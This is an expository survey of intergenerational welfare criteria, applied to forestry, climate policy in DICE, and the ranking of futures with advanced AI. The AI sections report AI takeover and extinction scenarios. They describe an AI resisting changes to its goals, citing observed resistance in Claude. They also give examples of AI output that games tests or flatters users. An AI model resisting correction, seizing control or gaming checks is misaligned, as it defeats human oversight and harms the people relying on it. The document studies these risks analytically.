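Non-existence counts as 0. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that the underlying lottery exists exactly when the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1% per period, the expected number of generations is 1,000, so the condition holds. If the population instead grows by 1% per period, the expected number of people is infinite and the condition fails. It also fails for a constant population with an extinction risk of 1/(t+2) in period t, even though extinction is eventually certain.

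In the fishery, the planner's reason for discounting matters a great deal. Suppose humanity's true risk of extinction is 0.1% per period. If the planner sets β = 0.999 to match, the chance that the fish die out while people still exist is only 0.07%. The fish's certain extinction in the table is then almost harmless, because it would nearly always come after the last person had died. If the planner instead uses β = 0.97 out of impatience, the chance is 39%. Discounting for extinction risk therefore avoids Ramsey's objection that discounting favours earlier generations, but it justifies only a discount rate as low as the actual risk.

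A planner cannot treat risks that a policy changes in the same way as risks it leaves unchanged. If welfare is 0.6 in every period and a policy cuts the risk of extinction per period from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected future lengthens from 1,000 periods to 10,000 and expected total welfare rises from 600 to 6,000. Khan and Stinchcombe point out that dividing by the expected length hides this improvement, because average welfare per period is still 0.6. Ranking by expected total welfare, however, would favor the longer future even if welfare fell to 0.07 per period, which many people would find hard to accept. The choice between totals and averages is a question of population ethics that discounting does not settle.

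Chichilnisky and colleagues also suggest a meaning for 1−θ, the tail weight in Chichilnisky's earlier criterion. They give weight ω, the probability that humanity never becomes extinct, to a mixture of liminf and limsup, and weight 1−ω to a discounted sum. The tail weight would then be a matter of fact rather than an ethical choice. But their main argument assumes that extinction is certain, so ω is zero and only the discounted sum remains.

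The two parts are also on different scales. If humanity can expect 1,000 generations in the event of extinction, a constant value of 0.6 contributes 600 to the sum, while an endless future at 0.6 contributes a tail value of only 0.6. Even with ω at one half, the tail would carry about 0.1% of the total weight. A planner must use averages in both parts to make 1−θ equal to ω. It is also hard to see why early generations should count if humanity eventually dies out but not if it survives.

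### Chichilnisky's axioms for catastrophic risk

The approaches so far all take expected values over possible futures. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) argues that expected utility itself neglects rare catastrophes. Her argument has the same form as the one about dictatorships of the present, with states of the world in place of dates.

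Suppose one option has an expected utility of 0.6 and another 0.5. Changing the outcomes in states with a total probability below 5% moves each figure by less than 0.05, so it cannot reverse the ranking. For any two options with different expected utilities, there is some such threshold, and Chichilnisky calls this insensitivity to small-probability events. Her axioms rule it out, along with the opposite fault of ignoring events of large probability, and require the criterion to be linear and continuous. The criteria that remain have the form

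λ × (expected utility) + (1−λ) × (a purely finitely additive term), with λ between 0 and 1.

This insensitivity is limited, because the risk needed to change the ranking depends on how close the options are. A 1% risk of falling from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers expected utility by 0.005, which can reverse the ranking of two options that otherwise differ by less than 0.005. Expected utility weights every catastrophe in proportion to its probability, but a planner can still object that this is too little weight.

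Her added term does not reliably give catastrophes extra weight. In her setting, a number such as the planet's average temperature describes each state, and the term ignores any bounded range of numbers, so a catastrophe that occurs only between four and six degrees of warming would get no extra weight. If catastrophe strikes at every temperature above some threshold, and the term puts its weight on ever higher temperatures, the catastrophe gets the full extra weight of 1−λ however unlikely it is. With λ = 0.9, a gamble that yields 1.0 except for a negligible chance of 0 then ranks above a safe 0.89 but below a safe 0.91, whether that chance is one in a million or one in a billion. The term is also linear, so a remote windfall would count as much as a remote disaster of the same size.

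Part of Chichilnisky's evidence that economists undervalue catastrophes is a calculation that losing all US agricultural produce would reduce the country's output by at most 2.5%. This shows a problem with using market prices to measure losses, whatever their probability. She also gives the example of an electricity company that maximises expected supply while minimising the chance of a blackout. But a penalty for each blackout state, weighted by its probability, is part of an expected utility, so by her own lemma a company that used one would still violate her axiom on rare events. The example supports giving catastrophes a sufficiently low utility, which requires no new axioms.

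### When the probabilities are unknown

A planner may not know how likely the permanent outcomes are. Suppose the chance of a 0.9 tail instead of a 0.1 tail lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The expected tail value is then between 0.26 and 0.66. The α rule, which earlier weighted the highs and lows of a single stream, now has the meaning that Hurwicz gave it and values the gamble at

0.26α + 0.66(1−α) = 0.66 − 0.4α.

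This is above a sure 0.6 only if α is below 0.15. Both tails settle, so the planner's attitude to fluctuation within a stream has no effect. Someone could reasonably use one α for fluctuating welfare and another for unknown probabilities. Khan and Stinchcombe note that tail criteria such as the liminf have the same mathematical form as extreme caution about unknown probabilities. This similarity does not show that the two kinds of caution have the same justification.

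An α low enough for the planner to accept the gamble is hard to defend, because the planner then overvalues both a gamble and its opposite, as happened with the alternating stream and its opposite. With α = 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.62, and the reverse gamble, which exchanges 0.9 and 0.1, is worth 0.70. The planner would choose either of them over a sure 0.6, and so is not responding to evidence about which outcome is likelier. At any single probability, at least one of the two gambles is worth no more than 0.5.

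Full caution (α = 1) can also lock in a poor future. It ranks a sure 0.27 above the gamble, although the gamble has the higher expected tail value whenever its chance of success is above 21.25%, which is true for nearly the whole range of possible chances. The safe choice is just as permanent, since every later generation then lives at 0.27. If evidence narrowed the chance of success to between 65% and 70%, the gamble would be worth at least 0.62 and would rank above a sure 0.6 at any α. This is one reason to delay an irreversible choice while there is more to learn.

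## Irreversible choices in resource and climate models

A planner managing a forest or the climate can choose among infinitely many streams, many of which differ only in when someone acts. The criteria differ sharply in how much worse a delay makes a stream.

### The highest welfare a resource can support for ever

Chichilnisky considers a renewable resource that people value both for the harvest and for the stock they leave standing, such as a forest that provides timber and habitat. A stock of size s grows by r(s) each period. If people harvest only this growth, the stock stays constant and so does welfare. The *green golden rule* is the stock at which this constant welfare is highest. The term dates at least to *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993).

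For example, let the stock s lie between 0 and 1, let its growth be 0.1 × s × (1 − s), and let welfare be 20 times the harvest plus 0.4 times the stock. No generation can harvest more than 0.03, which keeps welfare between 0 and 1. The forest grows fastest at a stock of 0.5, but the green golden rule is 0.6, because the larger standing forest adds more welfare than the slightly smaller harvest takes away.

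A planner who discounts the future settles at a lower resource stock than one who does not, because the discounting planner keeps an extra unit only if its return (the growth it adds plus the value of leaving it unharvested) is at least the discount rate.

| Policy | Long-run stock | Harvest | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, β = 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Discounting, β = 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.67 |
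| Discounting, β = 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| Green golden rule | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.72 |

If β is below about 0.89, the planner uses up the whole forest. Chichilnisky writes that even the discounting planner keeps a larger stock than the one at which the forest grows fastest, because people value the stock itself. In this example, the planner does so at β = 0.99 but not at β = 0.97.

She also connects the green golden rule to finite horizons. If a planner weights T generations equally, the best plan stays near the green golden rule for more of the horizon as T grows. Under a constant positive discount rate, the best plan stays a fixed distance away from it.

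### Why a best plan may not exist

Chichilnisky proved that her criterion, which gives the tail some weight, has a best plan in this forest model only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. Giving the tail some weight therefore doesn't guarantee a best plan that steers the forest to the green golden rule.

A forest at the discounted level for β = 0.97, where welfare is 0.672, illustrates the problem with a constant rate. To rebuild the forest to 0.6, people must stop harvesting for six periods and harvest less in a seventh. Welfare drops to about 0.2 during the six periods and then settles at 0.72. The table shows the value of this plan with θ = 0.5 for different starting dates.

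| Start of rebuilding | Discounted sum | Tail value | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.631 | 0.720 | 0.675 |
| After 10 periods | 0.642 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| After 100 periods | 0.670 | 0.720 | 0.695 |
| After 500 periods | 0.672 | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| Never | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

Each period of delay reduces the discounted cost of rebuilding by 3% and leaves the tail value at 0.72. Waiting one more period is therefore always better, but never rebuilding is worse than rebuilding now. *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model* (Asheim and Ekeland, 2015) finds the same problem in Ramsey's growth model.

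A discount rate that falls to zero removes the problem, but it also makes the tail term redundant. This is because maximizing the discounted part alone then leads to the green golden rule, which already has the highest possible tail value.

Endless postponement also does not arise when the damage is permanent. Chichilnisky also studies resources that never grow back, such as an ancient forest. Suppose felling a hectare yields a one-off benefit, while leaving it standing yields a smaller benefit in every period. With β = 0.97, a discounting planner fells the hectare if the one-off benefit is more than 33 times the recurring one. With θ = 0.5, the one-off benefit must be more than 67 times the recurring one. The planner then fells at once or never, because postponing the felling shrinks its benefit by 3% per period but does not shrink the loss to the tail.

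### Planners who cannot bind their successors

Chichilnisky's criterion has no optimum in Ramsey's model, so Asheim and Ekeland ask what generations with that criterion would do if they could not bind their successors and based their choices only on the stock they inherit.

The outcome depends on two levels of the stock. At the lower level, one more unit yields a return equal to the discount rate, so a discounting planner would stop there. At the higher level, the return is only θ times the discount rate.

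- If the inherited stock is below the lower level, generations build it up to that level and no further, as they would under discounting alone.
- If it is between the two levels, they keep it as it is.
- If it is above the higher level, they run it down to that level.

For example, if output is proportional to the square root of the stock and θ is 0.5, the higher level is four times the lower one and supports twice the consumption.

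The tail term can preserve a large stock through strategies like the one described earlier, in which a single breach sends everyone back to the discounted path. These strategies cannot build the stock up beyond the lower level. A generation that skips its share of the saving can expect the next one to make it up, so skipping does not affect the tail.

Many other equilibria exist. The three-part pattern emerges if each generation chooses an almost best equilibrium and expects its successors to do the same. An earlier draft, Asheim and Ekeland's *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game* (2014), derives the two levels but only sketches some of the proofs. It also reports that the tail term stops mattering as the discount rate approaches zero. If the tail weight approaches 1, generations conserve any inherited stock that isn't wastefully large.

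These strategies protect a stock but never restore it. In the square-root example, if a fire halved a forest at the higher level, later generations would keep it at that reduced size forever, although it could grow back. Asheim and Ekeland point out that sustainable discounted utilitarianism gives a similar pattern. Its plans are time consistent, so it needs no theory of how generations coordinate.

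### Emission cuts in a climate model

Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, compare three criteria in DICE-2008, William Nordhaus's model of economic growth, carbon emissions, warming and damage. The criteria are a sum of utility discounted at 1.5% a year, classical utilitarianism (the same sum without discounting), and Chichilnisky's criterion. Since the model ends in 2200, they use utility in that last period as the tail value. With θ = 0, only that period counts, a case they call the green golden rule.

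The control rate is the share of emissions that the policy prevents, and output is in trillions of dollars.

| Criterion | Control rate 2015 | 2055 | 2105 | Warming in 2195 | Gross output in 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 16% | 27% | 44% | 3.47 °C | 781 |
| Classical utilitarianism | 25% | 41% | 67% | 2.36 °C | 815 |
| Chichilnisky, θ = 10⁻⁹ | 18% | 27% | 46% | 3.27 °C | 799 |
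| Chichilnisky, θ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 29% | 100% | 2.31 °C | 318 |
| Chichilnisky, θ = 10⁻¹¹ or 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.94 °C | 322 |

The policy for θ = 10⁻¹⁰ resembles the postponed rebuilding of the forest. In 2015 it cuts emissions less than the discounting policy does, but it eliminates them by 2105. Botzen and colleagues observe that the generations in between receive the least concern and suggest that anyone who wants a smooth path may prefer classical utilitarianism.

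The tiny values of θ are hard to interpret. When the last period gets a weight of 1/60, the policy is identical to the discounting policy. In another version, the discounted sum and the final utility each get a weight of about 1, and the control rate rises by only one percentage point from 2105 onwards. Yet discounting at 1.5% for nearly two centuries divides a period's weight by about 18, so restoring the last period's full weight should have a larger effect. The two terms are probably on different scales, in which case these values of θ aren't comparable with the 0.4 to 0.7 of the earlier examples.

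The scale also explains why, oddly, lowering the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1% at θ = 10⁻¹¹ weakens climate policy and raises peak warming from about 1 °C to 2 °C. A lower rate makes the discounted sum larger, which reduces the relative importance of the last period. This would not happen if the weights in the sum always added up to 1.

The output figures cast doubt on the most extreme runs. With θ = 0, the planner cares only about the last generation, but leaves it $322 trillion of output in 2195. Classical utilitarianism leaves it $815 trillion, of which warming destroys only about 1.5%, so the θ = 0 planner should have chosen the classical policy by its own standard. Botzen and colleagues report that the solver found a global optimum in every run and that saving rates were the same throughout. But output in 2015 already varies from $56 trillion to $82 trillion between runs, which is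 hard to reconcile with equal saving. The immediate 100% cuts are therefore weak evidence of what concern for the tail requires.

The gap in warming between discounting and classical utilitarianism looks more reliable, though its size depends on the assumed damage. Under an alternative damage function by the economist Martin Weitzman, 6 °C of warming destroys about half of output. Warming in 2195 is 2.77 °C with discounting and 2.20 °C without, so the gap shrinks from 1.1 °C to 0.6 °C. If the climate responds more strongly to carbon dioxide, with 4 °C of warming per doubling instead of 3 °C, the figures are 3.77 °C and 2.51 °C.

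Botzen and colleagues checked their choice of horizon only by replacing the last period with the one before it, which changed nothing. Moving the horizon to 2300 or 2500 would be a stronger test. They acknowledge that the tail weight must grow as the last period moves further into the future, so a planner cannot choose θ without also choosing the horizon. Asheim and Ekeland object that the last period of DICE is not the infinite future, and that the study leaves out the problem of later planners overturning the policy.

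Sustainable discounted utilitarianism has a smaller effect in the same model. According to Botzen and colleagues, Simon Dietz and Asheim found in 2012 that it calls for only slightly stricter emissions cuts than discounting. The two criteria differ only when later generations are worse off than earlier ones, which in that study depended on the values of uncertain parameters.

### Stay with the risk or accept a bad generation

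DICE lets a planner adjust emissions by degrees. Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018), in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*, instead reduce the climate problem to one choice between two options. The world can be in four states:

- the lake, where welfare is 1 and the generation must choose;
- the trench, where welfare is 0 for ever;
- the passage, where welfare is 0 for one generation;
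- the shelter, where welfare is 1 for ever.

Option A is to stay in the lake, with a fixed risk that the next generation falls into the trench. Option B is to go through the passage, which leads to the shelter with certainty. Heitzig and colleagues compare this choice to one faced by a tribe that lives off the last big tree on an island. A storm may destroy the tree in any year. The tribe can build a boat from it and sail to a rich land, but a whole generation will suffer at sea and never arrive. In the climate case, A is continued growth and adaptation, and B is a rapid and costly end to fossil fuels.

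If every generation chooses A, the trench is certain in the end, so the long-run average, overtaking, liminf and limsup criteria all favour B. Judging by the worst-off generation gives a tie, since some generation has a welfare of 0 either way.

For the discounted sum, the formulas of Heitzig and colleagues imply that choosing B now is better than always choosing A if the risk per generation is above

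(1−β)² / (1−β+β²).

Each period is a generation of 25 years, so a discount rate of 1.5% a year gives a β of about 0.69. The tribe should then sail only if the risk is above 12% per generation. With β = 0.97 per generation, a risk of 0.1% is enough. Under discounting, the best plan is always either to sail at once or never to sail.

Chichilnisky's criterion is less decisive. With β = 0.69 and θ = 0.5, at any positive risk, sailing now is better than never sailing. But if the risk is below 4.3%, sailing one generation later is better still. At a risk of 1%, the best plan is to wait five generations. A best plan exists here, unlike in the forest example, because each delay puts the tail at risk. But the fifth generation faces the same choice and, by the same rule, prefers to wait five more, so nobody sails and the tree is eventually lost.

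Heitzig and colleagues find the same pattern when they combine discounting with an aversion to inequality between generations. With a risk of 1.5% and β = 0.9, for instance, the best delay is again five generations. If each generation must follow the same rule, the best rule is to choose A with about 83% probability and B otherwise.

Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, the tribe sails at once. This criterion gives no weight to the surplus of generations who live better than their future, so waiting only adds risk.

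Principles other than welfare criteria also lead to different choices. If each generation must avoid contributing to permanent collapse, it should choose B, but if it must pass on the same options it had, it should choose A, because nobody in the passage or the shelter has a choice left. The idea of a "safe operating space" for humanity supports B only if the lake lies outside that space. Heitzig and colleagues had expected most schools of thought to give a clear answer. Two practising Buddhists told them that the Buddhist position was obvious, but one then argued for A and the other for B.

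The disagreement comes partly from the extreme set-up. A always ends in the trench, so a planner who maximises expected tail value would choose B even if the voyage had only a 1% chance of success and storms were extremely rare.

### The value of keeping an option open

The tribe knows all the probabilities from the start and learns nothing by waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the value of a reversible choice. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, stress that irreversible destruction, such as the loss of Amazonia, harms later generations. Those generations may also value the lost resource more than the people who destroyed it did.

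Suppose a society can permanently dam a valley, which gives a welfare of 0.6 in each of two periods. If it leaves the valley alone, welfare is 0.5 in the first period. By the second period, research will have shown whether a nature reserve there would give a welfare of 0.9 or 0.1, with both results equally likely beforehand.

1. Building the dam now gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
2. A planner who ignores the research values the reserve at its average of 0.5. Waiting then seems to lead to the dam anyway, for a total of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so this planner builds now.
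3. A planner who expects to use the research will choose the reserve if it is worth 0.9 and the dam otherwise. The second period is then worth 0.75 on average, and waiting gives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

The chance to respond to the research is worth 0.15, enough to reverse the decision. No aversion to risk is involved.

If the second period represents the whole later future, the choice depends on the weight w of the first period. Waiting loses 0.1 now and gains 0.15 later, so it is better if w is below 0.6. Under a pure tail criterion, w is zero and waiting is always better. Much of the appeal of such criteria is that no temporary gain can justify giving up an option that might improve the tail.

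The defect appears when research can go on indefinitely. Suppose welfare stays at 0.5 until the society chooses between the dam and the reserve, and choosing after n periods gives an expected welfare of 0.75 − 0.15/(n+1) from then on. The first period of research raises this expected welfare from 0.60 to 0.675, and later periods add less and less. With β = 0.97, a discounting planner decides after four periods, and a planner using Chichilnisky's criterion with θ = 0.5 decides after six. Under a pure tail criterion, another period of research is always worthwhile, so the society never decides and its welfare stays at 0.5 forever, although choosing immediately would have given an expected welfare of 0.6.

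Even if the research ended after ten periods, the tail criterion would give no reason to act on it promptly. Waiting leaves the tail value unchanged only while the options remain available. Suppose that in the two-period version, waiting also carries a risk of permanent ruin, with a welfare of 0 from then on. A planner who maximises the expected tail value then waits only if this risk is below 20%. At 20%, waiting has an expected tail value of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as building the dam at once. A planner who also counts the 0.1 lost during the wait would switch to building at once at a lower risk.

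## Ranking trajectories of advanced AI

*Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) describes the arrival of transformative AI as a filter, after which civilisation will either grow much faster or vanish. Transformative AI means systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Developing it is irreversible, like damming the valley, but people disagree much more than they do about the dam over how good each outcome would be and how long it would last.

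### Faster growth against a date of extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare several such outcomes by discounted utility. In the first, people keep control of the main economic, political and military decisions, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. In the others, AI takes over these decisions permanently, and growth rises to as much as 40% a year. If the AI's goals match human flourishing and continue to do so, this growth continues forever. Otherwise, humanity dies out, either at once or in some later year T.

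The value of each outcome is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) dt, with u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

where the integral runs from the takeover to extinction, or for ever if there is none. Here C is consumption, ρ is the discount rate, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, u is the logarithm of C. Utility after extinction is 0.

Growiec and Prettner then calculate the extinction date at which a planner would be indifferent between slow growth and a boom that is certain to end in extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, a growth rate of 30% and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, that date is about 196 years after the takeover. They also find the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept for the chance of an endless boom.

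| γ | Earliest acceptable extinction date | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% |

At γ = 1.5, the growth rate has little effect on the date, which is 228 years if AI raises growth only to 5% and 194 years if it raises growth to 40%. The discount rate has a far larger effect. The date is 118 years at a discount rate of 5%, 613 years at 1% and 3,567 years at 0.2%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the date increases without limit, which agrees with the tail criteria, under which no extinction date is late enough.

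The figures also depend on the level of consumption at which utility is zero. The published tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, today's utility is already 99.5% of the highest possible, so even a perfect future could add very little. If today's consumption were 100 times the zero level, the same formulas would give an extinction date of 93 years and an acceptable immediate risk of 6%. At 10 times, they would give 55 years and 20%. Ord's comparison of risky technologies had the same weakness, because it also required a meaningful zero.

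Growiec and Prettner also consider an extinction risk that grows with consumption, for example because an AI with fixed goals ignores the side effects of the boom. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain, and the planner with γ = 1.5 never accepts the takeover. If the yearly risk levels off, the planner accepts the takeover only when it levels off at about 0.009% or less.

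Finally, they calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to make a takeover safe. With γ = 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption in every future year. This figure is less sensitive to the choice of zero, and is still 77% if today's consumption is 100 times the zero level. The loss is also less of a hardship than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, losing 87.5% of consumption only puts people seven years behind where they would otherwise be.

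### Does a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy later benefits. They would then invest less in the future, including in measures against extinction.

Their model has two risks per period: m, the chance that a given person dies, and M, the chance that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of the next period by (1−M)(1−m). Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by 1−M if the population is constant, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

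The paradox does not hold for every measure to reduce risk. If welfare is u in every period until extinction, and the risk of extinction is M per period, expected total welfare is u/M. Removing the whole risk for one period is therefore worth M × u/M, which equals u whatever the size of M. But reducing the risk for one period by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1u when M is 1% and 0.01u when M is 10%. Slow measures also lose value as M rises. Research that takes ten periods has a 90% chance of being finished before extinction when M is 1%, and a 35% chance when M is 10%.

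Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. The exception is large, since prevention is meant to lower the risk. The paradox explains more convincingly why frightened people might neglect schools or forests than why they would neglect AI safety.

### Five futures under four criteria

The outcomes in these models are extreme, but writers on advanced AI also describe futures in which people survive under a poor but stable regime, or in which AI systems replace people and flourish. The table assigns assumed utilities to five futures, each starting from a present level of about 0.6. All values in this and the following comparisons are calculated from such assumptions and don't indicate how likely each future is.

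| Future | Utility in each year |
|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | 0.6 for 20 years while developers make AI safe, then 0.95 for ever |
| Slow growth under human control | rises from 0.6 towards 0.8, closing 1% of the gap each year |
| Boom and extinction | 0.95 for 100 years, then 0 for ever |
| Mediocre regime | 0.4 for ever |
| AI successors | people live at 0.6 for 50 years and die out, then AI systems live at 0.9 for ever |

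The discounted sum uses β = 0.97. The mixture adds the liminf as its tail term, with θ = 0.5. The recursive rule is sustainable discounted utilitarianism. The last two rows show the successors' future, first with their welfare ignored and then with it counted in full.

| Future | Discounted sum | Liminf | Mixture | Recursive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
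| Slow growth | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Boom and extinction | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Mediocre regime | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Successors, ignored | 0.47 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Successors, counted | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Discounting ranks the boom first, as it did the decline stream. It would rank shared prosperity higher only if developers could make AI safe within four years. If they needed five, the planner would prefer a boom that starts now, even though it ends in extinction. A boom needs to last only 38 years to rank above slow growth. Growiec and Prettner's figure is much higher, at 196 years, mainly because a rise from 0.6 to 0.95 is a much larger gain than is possible when starting from 99.5% of the maximum.

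The other three criteria rank shared prosperity first but disagree about whether the boom is better than the mediocre regime. Under the liminf and the recursive rule, the boom, with a century at 0.95 followed by extinction, is worse than the mediocre regime, which stays at 0.4 forever. The mixture ranks the boom slightly higher, as it would for any θ above 0.44. It would rank the boom above slow growth only if θ exceeded 0.76, and above shared prosperity only if θ exceeded 0.89.

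### Would a lock-in really last?

Unlike extinction, a regime, good or bad, lasts only as long as something keeps it in place. Tail criteria are extremely sensitive to whether the regime lasts forever.

Suppose the mediocre regime has a 0.1% chance each year of giving way to permanent welfare of 0.95, and shared prosperity, once it arrives, has a 0.1% chance each year of falling permanently to 0.4. Both changes are certain to happen eventually, so the expected liminf becomes 0.95 for the mediocre regime and 0.4 for shared prosperity. The mixture also reverses its ranking, with 0.68 for the mediocre regime and 0.59 for shared prosperity. The discounted sums barely change, from 0.40 to 0.42 for the mediocre regime and from 0.79 to 0.78 for shared prosperity. A planner who relies on the tail therefore has to know whether a regime is permanent, and evidence that it would last a thousand years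 is not enough.

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. An AI that pursues almost any goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, since a changed AI would no longer pursue it. They report that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues have already observed this kind of resistance in Claude, Anthropic's language model. That is evidence of a tendency, but an AI with this tendency could still lack the power to resist for long.

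Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could also help an institution preserve its values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that the argument assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. They add that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights serve to prevent one from emerging. A government that used AI to suppress resistance might also come into conflict with the AI agents if they had their own goals.

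The historical point is weaker than it looks, because no past ruler had workers who could be copied at no cost and whose goals could be fixed in advance. Growiec and Prettner describe how one AI system might come to dominate the rest. Software can run on all available hardware, and a small lead could grow as an AI improves itself. If that is right, the absence of a dominant institution in the past is weak evidence about the future, but Goldstein and Salib's reply is strong if leads do not compound in this way.

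A related dispute concerns property in space. The philosopher William MacAskill warned in 2025 that whichever country or company first seizes resources there may keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib answer that early fortunes seldom determine later ones, citing Standard Oil and U.S. Steel, which no longer dominate their markets. They argue that trade moves resources to those who can use them best, and that high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. But these examples come from economies where courts and governments could restrain the largest owners, and Standard Oil lost its position after the government broke it up. They show that concentrated wealth need not last under such institutions, but not whether the institutions themselves would last.

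Goldstein and Salib also argue that locked-in values need not mean low welfare, because selfish people with fixed values can still satisfy one another's preferences through well-governed markets. They concede that this is less reassuring if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences, such as friendship or art.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowered people have permanently lost any real influence over the long-term course of civilisation, though they may still be prosperous. Handing decisions to AI does not amount to disempowerment if people can still take those decisions back. A utility stream reflects the loss of influence only if having a say is part of welfare. Otherwise, every criterion in the table gives prosperity under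 human control the same rank as equal prosperity under AI rule.

### Whose welfare counts

The successors' future ranks second or third if their welfare counts in full, but last or second to last if it does not count at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this choice as a single number. They call it the identity parameter, though *successor parameter* describes its role better. Writing it as s, total welfare is

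W = ∫ e^(−rt) × [U(human consumption) + s × V(AI activity)] dt,

where r is the discount rate. At s = 0, AI is a tool, and any resources it diverts from people are a pure loss. At s = 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants, and the same resources are an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the future worse, provided that the AI systems gained enough.

In the successors' future above, welfare is 0.6 for 50 years and 0.9 × s after that. The next table shows how high s must be for this future to rank above two others.

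| Criterion | Above the mediocre regime | Above slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | any s | 0.92 |
| Liminf | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Mixture | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Recursive rule | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The choice of criterion hardly matters when the successors' future is compared with slow growth. Under all four criteria, someone who gives the successors' welfare half the weight of human welfare will prefer slow growth, and someone who gives it equal weight will prefer the successors' future. The criterion matters more in the comparison with the mediocre regime, because under discounting the 50 human years in the successors' future are enough to rank it higher.

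The parameter s combines the factual question of whether AI systems have any welfare with the ethical question of how much their welfare should count if they do. Whether s = 0.5 means an even chance that the systems have full welfare or a certainty that their welfare counts half makes no difference under the discounted sum, the liminf and the mixture, but it does under the recursive rule. If their welfare counts half, the stream falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and is worth 0.45. If there is an even chance that they have none, the future is worth either 0.67 or 0, which averages 0.33. The mediocre regime, worth 0.4, therefore ranks below this future in the first case and above it in the second. A planner who is unsure whether AI systems can feel anything should therefore treat this as a probability and not as a lower weight.

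Catalini and colleagues apply the parameter s to a questionable quantity, AI activity, which they define as the work of AI agents that nobody has checked and that departs from what people wanted. Their examples include a tutor that pleases students by giving them the answers, and software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. They call such output "counterfeit utility". At s = 1, their formula counts this failed work as the welfare of the next generation. But a faulty program does not show that the system that wrote it is living well, and a system that does exactly what people want might have welfare too. It would be better to apply s to an estimate of the systems' own welfare.

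The number of successors could matter as much as their welfare. Growiec and Prettner note that if every member of a growing population counts, the effective discount rate is ρ−n, where n is the population growth rate. With ρ at 3%, a population of AI systems that grew by 20% a year would make the total infinite for any positive s. The five streams avoid this problem because they measure only how well individuals live, so a trillion successors at 0.9 count the same as a thousand at 0.9.

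### How close the present is to the ceiling

Every tail criterion in the table works only if welfare has an upper limit. In Growiec and Prettner's model, welfare has an upper limit only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1, utility grows without limit as consumption grows, so slow growth and the AI boom both have an infinite tail value. A gamble with a 1% chance of survival then has the same infinite expected tail value as one with a 99% chance, so the criterion cannot rank one above the other.

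With γ = 1.5, the tail values are finite but equal. An economy that grows by 1.75% a year approaches the same ceiling as one that grows by 30%, but the remaining gap halves every 79 years rather than every 4.6. A planner who looks only at the tail would therefore be indifferent between slow growth and perfectly safe AI, and would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth.

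In the table of five futures, by contrast, slow growth levels off at 0.8 and shared prosperity reaches 0.95. The same planner would then accept a risk of up to about 16% that AI leads to extinction instead. So the most important empirical question for a tail criterion is whether AI would raise the level that people can eventually reach or only help them reach the same level sooner. Under such a criterion, someone who expects human researchers to cure every disease in a thousand years has little reason to take any risk to do it in ten.

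Physical limits could also put a ceiling on welfare. Growiec and Prettner mention limits on energy, cooling and chip size, though they assume that investment can overcome them. If consumption could never exceed 1,000 times today's level, even logarithmic utility would be bounded, and today's utility would be about 61% of the maximum. With γ = 1.5, utility is bounded even without a cap on consumption, and today's utility is 99.5% of the maximum. The possible gain could justify a large gamble in the first case but almost none in the second. The difference depends on how far today's utility is below the ceiling, and therefore on where the scale's zero is set as well as on its maximum.

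### What a year of delay is worth

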